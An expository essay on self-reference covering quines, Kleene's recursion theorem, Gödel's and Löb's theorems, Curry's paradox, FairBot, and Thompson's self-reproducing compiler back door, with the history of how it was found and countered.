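# Why human intuition fails about self-referential systems, and how to guard against it

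## How a program or a sentence can refer to itself

A self-referential system contains, reasons about or acts on a description of itself. Examples include a sentence about its own provability, a compiler that compiles its own source code, and a software agent that predicts its own choice. Such systems occur in logic, computer security and decision theory, and in all three fields capable people have confidently made false predictions about them.

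Two computer programs play a one-round game in which each can cooperate or defect. Each reads the other's source code before it moves, then searches for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate. It cooperates if the search succeeds and defects if it fails. Do the two programs cooperate?

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) gives such a program, usually called FairBot, in a few lines of Python. It checks every string of text up to a fixed length k, in alphabetical order, for a valid proof that the opponent cooperates. When two FairBots meet, each must return one move or the other, because the code is deterministic and the search is finite. Levine (2026) observes in *Math for AI Safety* that their meeting looks at first like an infinite regress, because a proof about either program seems to require a proof about the other. Working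 out which move each program returns takes some background on what a proof is and how a program can get its own text.

### Formal systems and soundness

A formal system consists of a fixed language, axioms and rules of inference, all exact enough that a machine can check whether a given text is a proof. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by one of the rules. Checking a proof requires no insight, although finding one may require a great deal.

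The standard formal system for the natural numbers is Peano Arithmetic, or PA. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* builds it from seven basic axioms about "the next number", addition and multiplication, plus the principle of induction, which says that if 0 has a property, and the property always passes from a number to the next one, then every number has it. Induction adds infinitely many axioms, one for each formula, but a machine can still recognise each one.

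A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is sound if it proves only true statements, where "true" means true of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Soundness is a stronger condition than consistency, because a false axiom need not contradict the other axioms.

### How arithmetic can describe proofs

PA has symbols for numbers and for operations on numbers, but none for "formula" or "proof". In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel got round this by giving every text a number. Suppose the symbol 0 gets the number 1 and the symbol = gets the number 2. The formula 0=0 then becomes the sequence 1, 2, 1. Using these numbers as the exponents of successive primes packs the sequence into a single number, 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Factorising 90 recovers the formula. Many other schemes would work equally well, provided that the translation is mechanical in both directions.

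A proof is a sequence of formulas, so it gets a number too, and checking a proof becomes a calculation. "The number x codes a proof of the formula with number y" is a relation between two numbers, like "x is divisible by y", though far more tedious to write out. PA can express this relation, so it can also express the statement that *some* number codes a proof of a given sentence X. This statement is written □X.

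It is easy to confuse □X with "PA proves X". Levine explains that the latter is a statement people make about PA from outside, while □X is a sentence of arithmetic that can appear as a line in one of PA's own proofs.

This gives three different things that can hold of a sentence X:

- X is *true* if it holds of the natural numbers.
- X is *provable* if PA has a proof of it, in other words if □X is true.
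- X is *provably provable* if PA has a proof of □X.

If PA proves X, it also proves that X is provable, because the proof of X has a number and PA can prove that this number encodes a proof of X. PA can also prove this general pattern about itself, □X → □□X. But it usually cannot prove □X → X, even though □X → X is true for every X if PA is sound.

A search for a proof of X ends if there is one and runs forever if there is not, so the search can never establish that X has no proof. In fact, if PA is consistent, it proves no sentence of the form ¬□X ("X has no proof"). An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so if PA proved that even one sentence had no proof, it could prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent PA cannot do this.

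### A program that prints its own text

Each program in the opening puzzle tries to prove a statement of the form "the opponent cooperates when it is given *my* source code", so it needs its own full text as well as its opponent's. Intuitively, this seems impossible. If a program contained its own text, that text would contain another copy, and so on forever, so the program would have to be infinitely long.

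For the most obvious kind of program the objection is correct. The Python program

```
print('hello')
```

has 14 characters and prints 5 of them. Every program of this shape is nine characters longer than the plain text it prints, so none of them can print itself.

A program that manages it is called a quine, after the logician W. V. Quine. Opening the file that holds the source code and copying it out counts as cheating. The recipe in Loyola Marymount University's *Quine Programs* has two steps: store a piece of text with a gap in it, then print that text with the gap filled by the text itself. A first attempt in Python looks like this:

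```
s='s=%r';print(s%s)
```

The first half stores the text `s=%r` under the name `s`. The symbol `%r` marks the gap. The expression `s%s` means "take the text s and fill its gap with the text s, adding quotation marks". The output is

```
s='s=%r'
```

This is exactly the first half of the program, with the stored text and its quotation marks in place, and no second stored copy was necessary. What is missing is the other half, `;print(s%s)`. The remedy is to add those characters to the stored text. One detail needs care: inside the template a single % would mark another gap, so Python requires %% wherever the output should have %. The result is

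```
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)
```

Its output is that same line, character for character.

The whole program has 31 characters, but it stores only the 16-character template. The regress stops because the template has a gap where its own quotation would go. The program uses the stored text twice, once as the pattern to complete and once as the text that fills the gap. The intuition fails because a program can compute its own text instead of storing it verbatim.

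The same technique works outside Python. Loyola Marymount's page has similar quines in about a dozen languages, and the course notes *Recursion Theorem* include one in English: "Print out two copies of the following, the second one in quotes", followed by the same words in quotes.

### Kleene's recursion theorem

In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved the recursion theorem, which in plain words means that a programmer can use the instruction "take this program's own source code" and do any computation with that code. A program can therefore print its own code, count its own characters, simulate itself, or search for proofs about its own behaviour.

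Let f be any computable procedure that takes two inputs, the text of a program and some further data x. Then there is a program z such that, for every x, running z on x gives the same result as f(z, x). If f ignores x and returns the program text, then z returns its own text and is called a quine.

To prove this, let S(p, y) be the program you get by fixing the first input of program p as the text y. Let e be a program that computes f(S(t, t), x) on inputs t and x, and let z be S(e, e). Running z on x means running e on the inputs e and x, which gives f(S(e, e), x). Since S(e, e) is z, this equals f(z, x).

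Moschovakis (2010), in *Kleene’s Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, discusses eighteen results that depend on the theorem. He remarks that Kleene stated it "unbilled" in the last two lines of a section of a short note, and that the proof "has always seemed too short and tricky". When students asked Kleene how he had found it, he said he had just fiddled around with the operation S. So even people who can check every step of the proof may not feel that they see why it works.

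### The same construction for sentences

Sentences of arithmetic have no instructions to execute, but they do have numbers, and PA can describe the operation of putting a number into the gap in a formula. That is enough. Let A(x) be any property of numbers that PA can express, such as "x is even" or "x codes a sentence that has no proof". The diagonal lemma states that there is a sentence D for which PA proves

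D ↔ A(⌜D⌝),

where ⌜D⌝ is the number of D. Logicians call D a fixed point of A.

The proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* follows the quine closely. Let B(x) be the formula "the result of putting the number x into the gap of formula number x has property A", and let k be the number of this formula. Putting k into the gap of B(x) gives a sentence, D, which attributes property A to the result of putting k into the gap of formula number k. Since formula number k is B(x), that result is D, so D attributes property A to itself.

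| | Quine | Recursion theorem | Diagonal lemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | `s=%r;print(s%%s)` | the program e | the formula B(x) |
| Quoted copy | the string stored in `s` | the text of e, used as input | the number k |
| Filling the gap | `s%s` | S(e, e) | putting k for x |
| Result | a program that prints itself | a program z that uses its own text | a sentence D equivalent to A(⌜D⌝) |

The likeness is more than an analogy. Moschovakis derives a version of the lemma directly from the recursion theorem.

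Gödel applied the construction to the property "has no proof", which gives a sentence G equivalent to ¬□G. If PA proved G, it would also prove □G, because provable sentences are provably provable. But it would also prove ¬□G, from G and the equivalence, so PA would be inconsistent. Therefore, if PA is consistent, G has no proof in PA, and G is true because it is equivalent to the statement that it has no such proof. G is the standard example of a truth that PA cannot prove, though a different system can prove it by taking G as an axiom.

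People often describe G as a sentence that "says of itself" that it is unprovable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that this phrase suggests too much. The lemma guarantees only that D and A(⌜D⌝) have the same truth value and that PA can prove this, not that they have the same meaning. An argument based on what a self-referential sentence seems to "say", rather than on this equivalence, therefore relies on a figure of speech.

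### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

A similar intuition once seemed to put a limit on physical machines. The mathematician John von Neumann described it in his 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. On this view, a machine that builds another must contain a complete description of the second machine, plus the equipment to read the description and carry it out. The builder therefore ought to be more complicated than what it builds, and each generation of machines simpler than the last. Von Neumann granted the argument "some indefinite plausibility", but pointed out that living things contradict it, since they reproduce without loss and have grown more complex over long periods of evolution.

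His answer was a design with three components, placed in a reservoir full of loose parts:

1. A constructor, A, which builds whatever machine an instruction describes.
2. A copier, B, which duplicates any instruction without interpreting it.
3. A controller, C, which has A build the machine, has B copy the instruction, inserts the copy into the new machine and releases it.

The three together form a machine, D, and I_D is an instruction that describes D. With I_D inserted, D builds another D, copies I_D, and puts the copy inside the new D, so the offspring is identical to the parent.

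The instruction resembles a quine in that it has two uses, since A follows it and B copies it, and in that it describes only part of the whole. I_D describes D without I_D inside it, so von Neumann could fairly write that "no vicious circle is involved". D comes first, then I_D, then the combination of the two. If the instruction describes D plus another machine F, the automaton reproduces itself and also builds F.

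Von Neumann thought the old belief probably held for simple machines but failed above a certain minimum level of complication, past which machines could build others at least as complex as themselves. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, point out that he never defined "complication" precisely, so the threshold is a suggestion, not a theorem. They trace the existence of self-reproducing automata, which is better established, to Kleene's recursion theorem.

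### Harmless, contradictory and self-fulfilling self-reference

The philosopher Graham Priest, writing in Inference (2021), calls self-reference "something of the Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde of logic", because the same technique produces both deep theorems and paradoxes. Whether a given case is safe depends on what the system does with its own description.

A quine refers to itself without paradox because no step depends on how the whole process will turn out. The computer fills in the template and then prints it, and only one output is possible.

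The liar sentence, "this sentence is false", can be neither true nor false, because either would imply the other. PA avoids the contradiction because its language cannot express "x codes a true sentence", so the diagonal lemma cannot produce a liar sentence. The nearest property that PA can express is provability, and the same construction applied to it produces Gödel's unprovable sentence, which is not paradoxical.

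The two FairBots are different because both answers look possible. If both cooperate, each search must have found a proof of the other's cooperation, and if both defect, neither search found one. Nothing in either supposition rules it out, so checking for contradictions cannot decide between them. The self-reference is self-fulfilling, because a proof that the programs cooperate would itself make them cooperate. Only one answer is correct, though, since only finitely many strings have k characters or fewer, and either one of them is a proof of cooperation or none is. Logicians understand such loops through Löb's theorem of 1955, which concerns sentences that PA can derive from their own provability.

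## Sentences that assert their own provability

Löb's theorem answered a question that the American logician Leon Henkin asked in 1952 about a sentence equivalent to its own provability. By then self-reference had overturned two beliefs that leading mathematicians confidently held: that every condition defines a set, and that mathematics could prove its own consistency.

### Russell's paradox

The German logician Gottlob Frege devoted most of his career to deriving arithmetic from logic. His system implied that every condition determines a set. For example, "is a teacup" determines the set of all teacups, and a contradictory condition determines the empty set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell's Paradox* explains that this principle followed from Frege's Basic Law V and was not itself an axiom. Basic Law V states that two concepts have the same extension (roughly, the same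 set of instances) exactly when the same things fall under both.

In 1901 Bertrand Russell considered the condition "is not a member of itself". Most familiar sets satisfy it, since the set of all teacups is not a teacup. Let R be the set of all sets that satisfy it. Then for every set x,

x ∈ R ↔ x ∉ x,

and putting R for x gives R ∈ R ↔ R ∉ R, which is a contradiction. The reasoning does not depend on anything peculiar to sets. It also shows that no village has a barber who shaves exactly those villagers who do not shave themselves. In the barber's case we can simply conclude that there is no such barber. Frege could not say the same of R, because Law V guaranteed that R exists.

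Russell at first suspected a trivial mistake. In the chapter on *Principia Mathematica* in *My Philosophical Development*, he recalled inspecting each step "under a logical microscope" and finding nothing wrong. He wrote to Frege on 16 June 1902, when the second volume of Frege's *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* was in press. Frege expressed "consternation" in his reply, which MacTutor's *16th June* quotes, and conceded that Law V was false.

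Frege then added a hasty appendix with a weaker law, under which two concepts share an extension if they agree on everything except, possibly, those extensions themselves. The change directly targeted the self-referential case, but it also failed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege’s and Russell’s Ways Out of the Paradox*, the philosopher Roy Cook has shown that in Frege's system the amended law can hold only if there is at most one object. The system already contains two, the truth values true and false. Set theorists today give up the original principle instead. In their approach, a condition picks out a subset of a set that already exists, and no set contains everything.

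### The liar and Tarski's theorem

By turning the liar paradox into an argument by contradiction, the logician Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic expresses truth. Suppose there were a formula True(x) for which

True(⌜A⌝) ↔ A

held for every sentence A of arithmetic. Logicians call this pattern the T-schema. It only spells out what "true" ordinarily means: "snow is white" is true exactly if snow is white. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence L equivalent to ¬True(⌜L⌝). The T-schema for L makes True(⌜L⌝) equivalent to L, so L is equivalent to its own negation, which is impossible. Therefore no such formula exists.

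Arithmetic can express provability, so provability and truth cannot coincide. If PA proved exactly the true sentences, its provability formula would satisfy the T-schema, which Tarski's theorem rules out. So if PA is sound, there is a true sentence that it does not prove.

Tarski's remedy for the paradox was a hierarchy of languages. Each language can have a truth predicate for the language below it, but not for itself, so no liar sentence can be formed at any level. We can therefore discuss the truth of arithmetical sentences, but only in a richer language.

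### Hilbert's programme and Gödel's theorems

In 1921 the mathematician David Hilbert set out a plan to settle the foundations of mathematics "once and for all". According to *Hilbert's Program Then and Now* (Zach, 2005), the plan was to put classical mathematics into formal systems and then prove those systems consistent by "finitary" means, using only elementary reasoning that doesn't appeal to infinite objects. Such a proof would have reassured even those who distrusted classical mathematics. By 1928, according to *The Rise and Fall of the Consistency Programme* (IMA, 2026), Hilbert probably believed the plan would succeed completely, and he claimed that a consistency proof for arithmetic already existed.

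Gödel published his two incompleteness theorems in 1931. The first states that there is a sentence PA can neither prove nor refute. That sentence is G, which is equivalent to ¬□G, and if PA is consistent then it does not prove G. To show that PA does not refute G either, Gödel needed a slightly stronger assumption called ω-consistency, which means that PA never proves "some number has property P" while also proving, for each of 0, 1, 2 and so on separately, that this number lacks P. Suppose PA proved ¬G. It would then prove □G, "some number codes a proof of G". But G has no proof, so PA also proves of each particular number that it does not code one, which violates ω-consistency. J. Barkley Rosser later constructed a different sentence for which consistency is enough.

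The second theorem states that PA, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. Write ⊥ for the false sentence 0=1. PA is consistent exactly when ⊥ has no proof, so the sentence ¬□⊥ expresses its consistency. The argument that a consistent PA does not prove G is elementary enough for PA itself to carry out, so PA proves

¬□⊥ → ¬□G.

The right-hand side is equivalent to G. So if PA also proved ¬□⊥, it would prove G, which PA cannot do if it is consistent.

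Hilbert had hoped to prove strong systems consistent using weak, finitary methods. On the usual view that PA can reproduce finitary reasoning, the second theorem means that such methods cannot prove even PA consistent. John von Neumann and Jacques Herbrand thought this undermined Hilbert's programme, while Gödel and Hilbert's collaborator Paul Bernays thought it left room for proof theory to develop, as *In the Shadow of Incompleteness* recounts. The programme already contained some self-reference before Gödel's work. *The Collapse of the Hilbert Program* (2021) argues that it involved a general claim about all statements of a certain logical form, and that this claim itself has that form.

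### Henkin's question

Gödel's sentence is equivalent to its own *un*provability. Henkin asked what happens without the "un". In the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* he described a formula with number q which expresses that the formula with number q is provable, and asked whether it is provable or independent. In present notation this is a sentence H for which PA proves

H ↔ □H.

It is hard to see what could settle whether PA proves H. In Gödel's case, supposing that G has a proof leads to a contradiction, so G has none. With H, neither supposition leads to a contradiction. If PA proves H, then □H and H are both true, and if it does not, both are false. The "truth-teller", "this sentence is true", is similar, since we can call it true or false without contradiction and nothing else seems to decide the question. One might even guess that H has no proof, because a proof would seem to have nothing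 to start from except H itself.

Unlike the truth-teller, H has a definite truth value even if true and false look equally coherent, because either some number codes a proof of H or none does.

Henkin did not offer a third possibility, that PA refutes H. Halbach and Visser suggest a reason in *The Henkin Sentence*. If PA proved ¬H, it would also prove ¬□H, and therefore its own consistency. They add that Gödel's 1931 paper already contained everything needed to ask the question, but nobody asked it for 21 years.

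### Kreisel's reply

The first answer came from the logician Georg Kreisel in 1953, and it was that it depends. Kreisel counted a formula P(x) as expressing provability if it passes a simple test: for every number n, PA proves P(n) exactly when PA proves the formula with number n. Many formulas pass, and they do not all give the same result. Henkin suggested simplified versions of Kreisel's two examples:

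- Let P₁(x) be "x = a, or the formula with number x has a proof", where a is the number of the sentence P₁(a). PA proves P₁(a) immediately, because a = a.
- Let P₂(x) be "x ≠ b, and the formula with number x has a proof", where b is the number of the sentence P₂(b). PA refutes P₂(b) immediately, again because b = b.

Both formulas pass the test. P₁ differs from the standard formula only in automatically including sentence number a, which is provable. P₂ differs only in excluding sentence number b, which is refutable and so has no proof if PA is consistent. If passing the test is enough to express provability, then P₁(a) and P₂(b) both express their own provability, although PA proves the first and refutes the second.

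In his 1954 review of the paper, Henkin objected that P₁ expresses "provable or equal to a", which differs in meaning from "provable" even though it holds of the same sentences. The direct way to express provability is "some number codes a proof of x", and Kreisel had not determined what happens with that formula.

Kreisel's examples are contrived, but they show that two descriptions can pick out exactly the same set of provable sentences and still lead to opposite answers when a sentence applies the description to itself. Settling Henkin's question therefore requires knowing which facts about provability PA can *prove*, as well as which sentences are provable.

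### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb, then at the University of Leeds, supplied those facts. Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, listed five conditions that the standard provability formula satisfies. Halbach and Visser point out that three are enough. For all sentences A and B:

- **Necessitation.** If PA proves A, then PA proves □A.
- **Distribution.** PA proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
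- **Internal necessitation.** PA proves □A → □□A.

We saw both forms of necessitation when we introduced □. Distribution holds because a proof of A → B followed by a proof of A becomes a proof of B once we add B as the last line.

Löb's first version dealt only with Henkin's sentence. An anonymous referee pointed out that the method proved something more general, and Henkin later confirmed to Visser that he had been the referee. The general result is now called Löb's theorem:

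> If PA proves □X → X, then PA proves X.

The proof uses a sentence Ψ equivalent to "if Ψ is provable, then X", which exists by the diagonal lemma. If □X → X is a theorem of PA, then so is every line below.

| Line | Theorem of PA | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → X) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | Ψ → (□Ψ → X) | one half of line 1 |
| 3 | □(Ψ → (□Ψ → X)) | necessitation, line 2 |
| 4 | □Ψ → □(□Ψ → X) | distribution, line 3 |
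| 5 | □Ψ → (□□Ψ → □X) | distribution, line 4 |
| 6 | □Ψ → □□Ψ | internal necessitation |
| 7 | □Ψ → □X | lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □X → X | the assumption |
| 9 | □Ψ → X | lines 7 and 8 |
| 10 | Ψ | line 9 and the other half of line 1 |
| 11 | □Ψ | necessitation, line 10 |
| 12 | X | lines 9 and 11 |

Lines 1 to 7 show, without using the assumption, that if Ψ had a proof, X would have one too. The assumption then takes us from "X has a proof" to X, which gives line 9. Ψ is equivalent to line 9, so PA has now proved Ψ. PA can therefore also prove that Ψ has a proof, and X follows.

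The argument never assumes X, □X or Ψ, so it isn't circular, though it may feel that way. *Arithmetical and set-theoretic semantics of the logic of problems and propositions* (2026) derives a constructive form of the theorem, in which a computable function converts any proof of □X → X into a proof of X.

Löb's theorem answers Henkin's question. PA proves H ↔ □H, so it proves □H → H, and by Löb's theorem it proves H. The same argument applies to every sentence that PA proves equivalent to its own provability, however one constructs it. All of these sentences are therefore theorems and equivalent to 0=0.

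### What the theorem implies about trust in proofs

By Löb's theorem, PA proves □X → X only for those X that it also proves. This is counterintuitive because, if PA is sound, □X → X is true for every X and seems modest enough for PA to prove. If X is an open conjecture, a proof in PA that "a PA proof of X would be reliable" is enough to show that PA proves X.

Concluding from the theorem that H is *true* requires the further premise that PA is sound. Lajevardi and Salehi (2023), in *On a fallacy concerning I-am-unprovable sentences*, show why this premise matters by considering systems that are consistent but unsound, such as PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". If such a system is strong enough for Löb's theorem, it proves a false sentence that it also proves equivalent to that sentence's own provability. So it is a fallacy to argue "this sentence says it has a certain property,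 it has the property, therefore it is true". They find an argument of this form in Gödel's informal introduction to his 1931 paper, where he concludes "at once" that his sentence is true because it says it is unprovable and is unprovable. This step is very easy to take without noticing, though the gap did not affect Gödel's theorems, and he may have been taking soundness for granted in that passage.

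The three properties also explain what is wrong with Kreisel's refutable example. Call the sentence K, so that K is P₂(b). PA proves that K is not "provable" in the sense of P₂. PA also proves ⊥ → K, since anything follows from a falsehood. If P₂ satisfied distribution, PA could prove that ⊥ is not "provable" either, and so prove its own consistency. A consistent PA cannot do this, so P₂ violates distribution. With K in place of X, the proof of Löb's theorem fails at line 5, which needs distribution to derive the "provability" of K.

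Some variants are less contrived than Kreisel's, and the answer to Henkin's question is less typical than it looks. Halbach and Visser mention a notion of provability due to Solomon Feferman, which has consistency built into its definition. For that notion there are infinitely many "I am provable" sentences, no two of them equivalent. They also mention sentences that assert their own truth in a restricted sense that arithmetic can express. Whether such a sentence is provable, refutable or neither depends on how formulas are numbered and how the sentence is made to refer to itself. It was therefore reasonable in 1953 to expect the answer to Henkin's question to depend on such details, and it took a proof to show that for standard provability it doesn't.

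Kreisel later reversed his position. Visser (2026), in *On a Theorem by Bezboruah and Shepherdson*, reports that Kreisel came to hold that a formula does not express provability in a system unless the system can verify conditions like Löb's for it. Visser thinks this goes too far in the other direction, because it would make the meaning of an arithmetical sentence vary with the system in which one tries to prove it.

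### The second incompleteness theorem again

When X is ⊥, the assumption of Löb's theorem becomes □⊥ → ⊥. Since ⊥ is false, this is equivalent to "not □⊥", which means that PA is consistent. This case of Löb's theorem is therefore Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: if PA proves its own consistency, it proves ⊥.

In a short 1933 paper, Gödel noted that no system containing arithmetic can prove □X → X for every X, because proving it when X is a contradiction would prove the system's own consistency. Löb generalized this by showing that PA proves □X → X only when it proves X.

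Some readers may find a proof in the opposite direction easier to believe than the twelve lines above. Suppose PA does not prove X. Then adding ¬X to its axioms produces a new system that is still consistent. The second incompleteness theorem applies to this system too, so it cannot prove its own consistency. PA can prove that the new system is consistent exactly when PA has no proof of X, so the new system does not prove ¬□X. Therefore PA does not prove ¬X → ¬□X, which is the contrapositive of □X → X.

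### Curry's paradox

Löb ended his paper, again at the referee's suggestion, with a puzzle about the sentence "If this sentence is true, then so is A," where A can be any sentence. The logician Haskell Curry had published a paradox of this kind in 1942.

Let C be the sentence "if C is true, then Julius Caesar was a frog". Suppose that C is true. Then what it states is true, so if C is true, Caesar was a frog. We are supposing that C is true, so Caesar was a frog. This shows that *if* C is true, Caesar was a frog. But this is what C states, so C is true, and therefore Caesar was a frog. The same argument works for any other conclusion. Unlike the liar sentence, C does not contain the word "not".

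Apart from the change from "provable" to "true", this is nearly the same argument as Löb's:

| Stage | With "true" | With "provable" |
|---|---|---|
| Self-referential sentence | C ↔ (True(C) → X) | Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → X) |
| Unpack it | True(C) → (True(C) → X), by the T-schema | □Ψ → (□□Ψ → □X), by necessitation and distribution |
| Merge the two conditions | True(C) → X | □Ψ → □X, by internal necessitation |
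| Get from □X to X | not needed | needs a proof of □X → X |
| Recover the sentence | C | Ψ |
| Apply the predicate to it | True(C), by the T-schema | □Ψ, by necessitation |
| Conclusion | X | X |

The two columns diverge at the second stage. The T-schema lets us infer C from "C is true". The corresponding step for provability would be □Ψ → Ψ, which PA does not prove in general. Löb's proof therefore has to unpack Ψ inside the □, and it reaches only □X where Curry's argument already has X. Getting from □X to X requires □X → X. PA can prove this implication for Henkin's sentence by construction. If PA is consistent, it cannot prove the implication for a falsehood such as 0=1, so the argument stops at □X.

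On the standard view, Curry's argument goes wrong when it applies the T-schema to C itself. Both columns use the same sound logic, but logicians have proved that □ has the three properties in Löb's argument, whereas we only assumed, wrongly, that truth obeys the T-schema for every sentence, including sentences that mention truth. Treated as a refutation of that assumption, Curry's argument gives a second proof of Tarski's theorem, which says that a consistent system that can form such sentences has no predicate satisfying the full T-schema.

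Graham Priest rejects this diagnosis. In Inference he objects that the parallel is imperfect, because the standard view makes some instances of the T-schema untrue, while every instance of □X → X is true and some are merely unprovable. An axiom system for arithmetic is supposed to capture the truths of arithmetic, so he thinks we should want one that proves all these instances. Some systems do. They prove every truth of arithmetic and tolerate some contradictions without proving everything, but they give up the general rule that B follows from A and A → B, which Löb's proof uses throughout. Losing that rule is a serious drawback, and Löb's result still holds for PA. But Henkin's question is open for these systems, since nobody yet knows whether they prove his sentence.

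## Compilers that copy a hidden back door into themselves

Henkin's sentence seemed as if it could be either true or false, but Löb proved that it must be true. Programmers made the opposite mistake about compilers that compile themselves when they assumed that the source code determines what the compiler does. The same source code can produce either a clean compiler or one with a hidden back door, depending on which of the two compiles it. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, made this widely known in 1984. Many experts then wrongly concluded that no test could expose such a back door.

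### Why compilers compile themselves

Programmers write source code, and a compiler translates it into an executable, a long string of numerical instructions that the computer runs. People can read source code, but almost nobody reads executables. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, calls an executable "corrupted" if it does not always behave as its supposed source code specifies.

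A compiler is itself a program, often written in the language it compiles. A C compiler, for example, may well be written in C, so its developers need a working C compiler to turn its source code into an executable. They use the previous version, which they compiled with the version before that, and so on back to an early compiler built by other means. Fisher (2018), in *Bootstrapping a C compiler*, remarks that the widely used compiler GCC has a long ancestry of this kind, "completely lost to the sands of time".

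A compiler's ancestry normally doesn't matter, because if the old compiler translates correctly, the new executable does what the new source code specifies. It therefore seemed that a patient person could find out what a program does by reading its source code and the compiler's, then recompiling both.

### The Air Force evaluation of Multics

Two US Air Force officers found the flaw in this reasoning a decade before Thompson's lecture appeared. In *Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974), they tested the operating system Multics by breaking into it, and then considered how an intruder could keep access. A small change to an executable leaves no trace in the source code, but recompiling the program removes it, so administrators could clear out such changes by regularly recompiling everything.

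An intruder could defeat this precaution by changing the compiler. Most of the core of Multics was written in PL/I, so an altered PL/I compiler could insert a back door whenever it compiled part of the core. The compiler was also written in PL/I, so it could reinsert the alteration whenever it compiled its own source code, and the alteration would survive "even a complete recompilation of the entire system". Karger and Schell did not build this back door, but they guessed that it would cost perhaps five times as much as the attacks they had carried out, which they considered a trivial sum for a foreign agent.

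Karger and Schell did check whether a manufacturer would unknowingly distribute a simpler back door. In *Thirty Years Later* (2002), they recall planting a disarmed one in the Multics development system at MIT, and the manufacturer, Honeywell, delivering it from there to the Pentagon. Their earlier report hinted at the back door, but nobody found it until about a year after that report was published.

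### Thompson's three stages

The lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) builds up the compiler back door attack in three stages. Thompson had read about the attack in an Air Force document that he could no longer identify. Karger and Schell later sent him a copy of their report, and he corrected the citation in a reprint.

The first stage is a quine. Thompson also needed the facts that another program can easily write a quine and that a quine can carry any amount of extra text, which it reproduces along with the rest.

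In the second stage, a compiler's executable retains information after it has been removed from the source code. C programmers write `\n` for the character that starts a new line. The compiler's code for handling this amounts to "on reading `\n`, produce the character `\n`". This circular-looking rule works because the executable that compiles it already contains the number for the newline character.

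Suppose the compiler's programmers now want `\v` to stand for a vertical tab, which is character number 11. They can't write "on reading `\v`, produce `\v`", because the existing compiler does not accept `\v`. So they write 11 instead, compile, and install the result. The new compiler accepts `\v`, so they can replace 11 in the source code with `\v`. From then on, each compiler built with the previous one translates `\v` as 11, although the source code no longer contains that number. Thompson called this "as close to a 'learning' program as I have seen".

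In the third stage, the compiler acquires a back door in the same way. Thompson made two additions to its source code:

1. When the input is the Unix login program, compile an altered version that also accepts a password known to Thompson.
2. When the input is the compiler itself, put both additions back in.

The second addition needs the quine because the code it inserts has to include a complete copy of itself. Thompson compiled the altered source code once, installed the executable, and deleted both additions from the source code. Each compiler built from the clean source code still had the back door, and so did each login program.

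Reading every line of both programs' source code would not reveal the back door. Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people from untrusted code. He added that an attacker could just as well hide a back door in an assembler, a loader or a processor's microcode.

### Running Thompson's code

Thompson had actually carried out the attack at Bell Labs in the 1970s. At a conference in March 2023, he mentioned that he still had the code and that nobody had ever asked for it, so the programmer Russ Cox asked. *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (Cox, 2023) includes the code with a commentary and dates it to June 1975 at the latest. The code consists of 99 lines of C and a 20-line script, and was simpler than Cox had expected.

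Cox ran the code in an emulator of the 1975 version of Unix. The honest compiler's executable has 10,724 bytes, and the altered one has 12,918. When each compiled the same clean source code, it produced a file of its own size. The altered compiler's first copy differed from the original in a few bytes because the compiler records the name of the source file, but the next copy was identical to the first. Cox then rebuilt the compiler and the login program from clean source code and logged in with the back-door password. He also wrote a harmless variant for the current compiler of the language Go, which shows that the method does not depend on anything peculiar to the 1970s.

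Wheeler writes in his dissertation that another group at Bell Labs used Thompson's compiler and never detected the attack. According to accounts that Cox collected, however, the group noticed that the compiler grew each time it compiled itself. A bug in Thompson's code was adding one byte per generation. The group experimented with the compiler until the self-copying part broke, which left them with a clean version. Thompson is not sure that they ever understood what they had found. A careful attacker would avoid this bug, so the episode is weak evidence of how easy such a back door is to notice.

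### Why the obvious checks fail

Write c(s, X) for the executable that results from compiling the source code s with the compiler executable X. Let s be the clean source code of a compiler, A an honest executable of it, and A′ one with Thompson's back door. Then

c(s, A) = A and c(s, A′) = A′.

Both executables are fixed points, meaning that each reproduces itself when used to compile s. Recompiling a compiler and checking that it reproduces itself is a common test for accidental errors, but it cannot distinguish A from A′, because both pass.

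The back door acts only on very specific inputs, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal it. Reading the executable directly is impractical for a large compiler. According to Wheeler, Thompson had also altered the disassembler, the tool people would use to read the executable.

It is more promising to compile s with an unrelated compiler, T, and compare the result with the suspect executable. But two compilers almost never produce the same bytes from the same source code, so a difference is no evidence of an attack. The test would have to determine whether two different executables always *behave* the same way, and no general procedure can do that. If some procedure D could, we could write two programs that each run D on the pair of them, then behave differently if D answers "equivalent" and alike if it answers "different", so D would be wrong in both cases.

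Thompson argued in his lecture that examining source code is not enough. Many of his readers generalised this to every possible test, which was understandable but went further than his argument supports. When Schneier (2006) introduced Wheeler's first paper on the subject, in *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, he wrote that "everyone knows that there's no defense".

### Diverse double-compiling

The test Wheeler developed is called diverse double-compiling. Henry Spencer suggested it in a few sentences in 1998, and others repeated the idea online, but nobody seems to have carried it out. When someone raised the subject on the GCC mailing list in 2004, one reply was "I guess we all sorta hope someone else is doing it". Wheeler published the first demonstration in 2005 and a longer treatment, with proofs, in his 2009 dissertation.

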